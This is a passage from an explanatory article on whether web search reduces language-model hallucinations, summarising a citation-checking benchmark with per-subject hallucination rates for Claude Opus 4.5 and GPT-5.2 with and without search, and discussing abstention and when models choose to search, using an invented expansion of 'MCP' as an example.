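Search nearly solves the problem for short, well-documented facts. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search reached 95.1% on SimpleQA, where about 3% of the questions are thought to contain errors. Search should work similarly well for many acronyms if a public page spells them out.

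They built their benchmark to be harder. It starts from 950 questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and code, and a second model asks two follow-up questions in each conversation. Outside coding, the tested model has to cite a source for each factual claim. A judging system then finds the sources, including full papers, and counts a claim as hallucinated if its source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. The benchmark's hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that fail or, for code, the share of responses that contain an invented package, function or argument.

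The table gives these rates, in percent, for the two models that the team tested both with and without search.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search | GPT-5.2, reasoning | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research questions | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

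Search cut both averages, but GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with search on legal cases, and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse with it on code.

The figures without search may understate how accurate the answers were. A model working from memory has to recall a source as well as a fact, and a true claim with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination. Some of the improvement with search therefore comes from better citations rather than fewer false statements. The judge was also imperfect, agreeing with two human annotators on 88% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, in a check of just over 120 claims. The models date from late 2025, so current ones may do better.

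Search reduced citation errors by a larger proportion than unsupported claims. On research questions, the share of claims with a wrong or nonexistent source fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. The share that the cited source didn't support fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus and from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from search results. Opus cited more encyclopedia pages and GPT-5.2 cited more papers, which may explain why Opus had fewer unsupported claims with search.

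For an obscure acronym, this suggests that search is better at confirming that the name exists than at getting every detail about it right. The expansion is often on the first line of a page, but the explanation of what the thing does may be deep in a manual. A model that has read only a summary may still guess the rest.

Jung and Gonen noticed that search often helps consumer chat assistants decline questions about invented names, probably because it finds nothing. But a search for a rare real name may return a few loosely related pages, which the model can use to make up an answer. Search also tends to find less in languages other than English, and some hospitals and government bodies can't allow it for privacy or security reasons, so the model's own ability to abstain matters most in those settings.

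A search tool also helps only if the model uses it. Jackson and colleagues point out that a poorly calibrated model may use tools when it doesn't need them and fail to use them when it does. A model with high confidence that MCP stands for "Multi-Client Persistence" may answer without searching. If it does search, it may put the false expansion in the query and get pages about database persistence, which seem to confirm the mistake. A safer query keeps the letters as the user typed them, along with any product the user named. Searching for "MCP Supabase" can lead to a page that spells out the acronym, even if the expansion wasn't in the model's training data.
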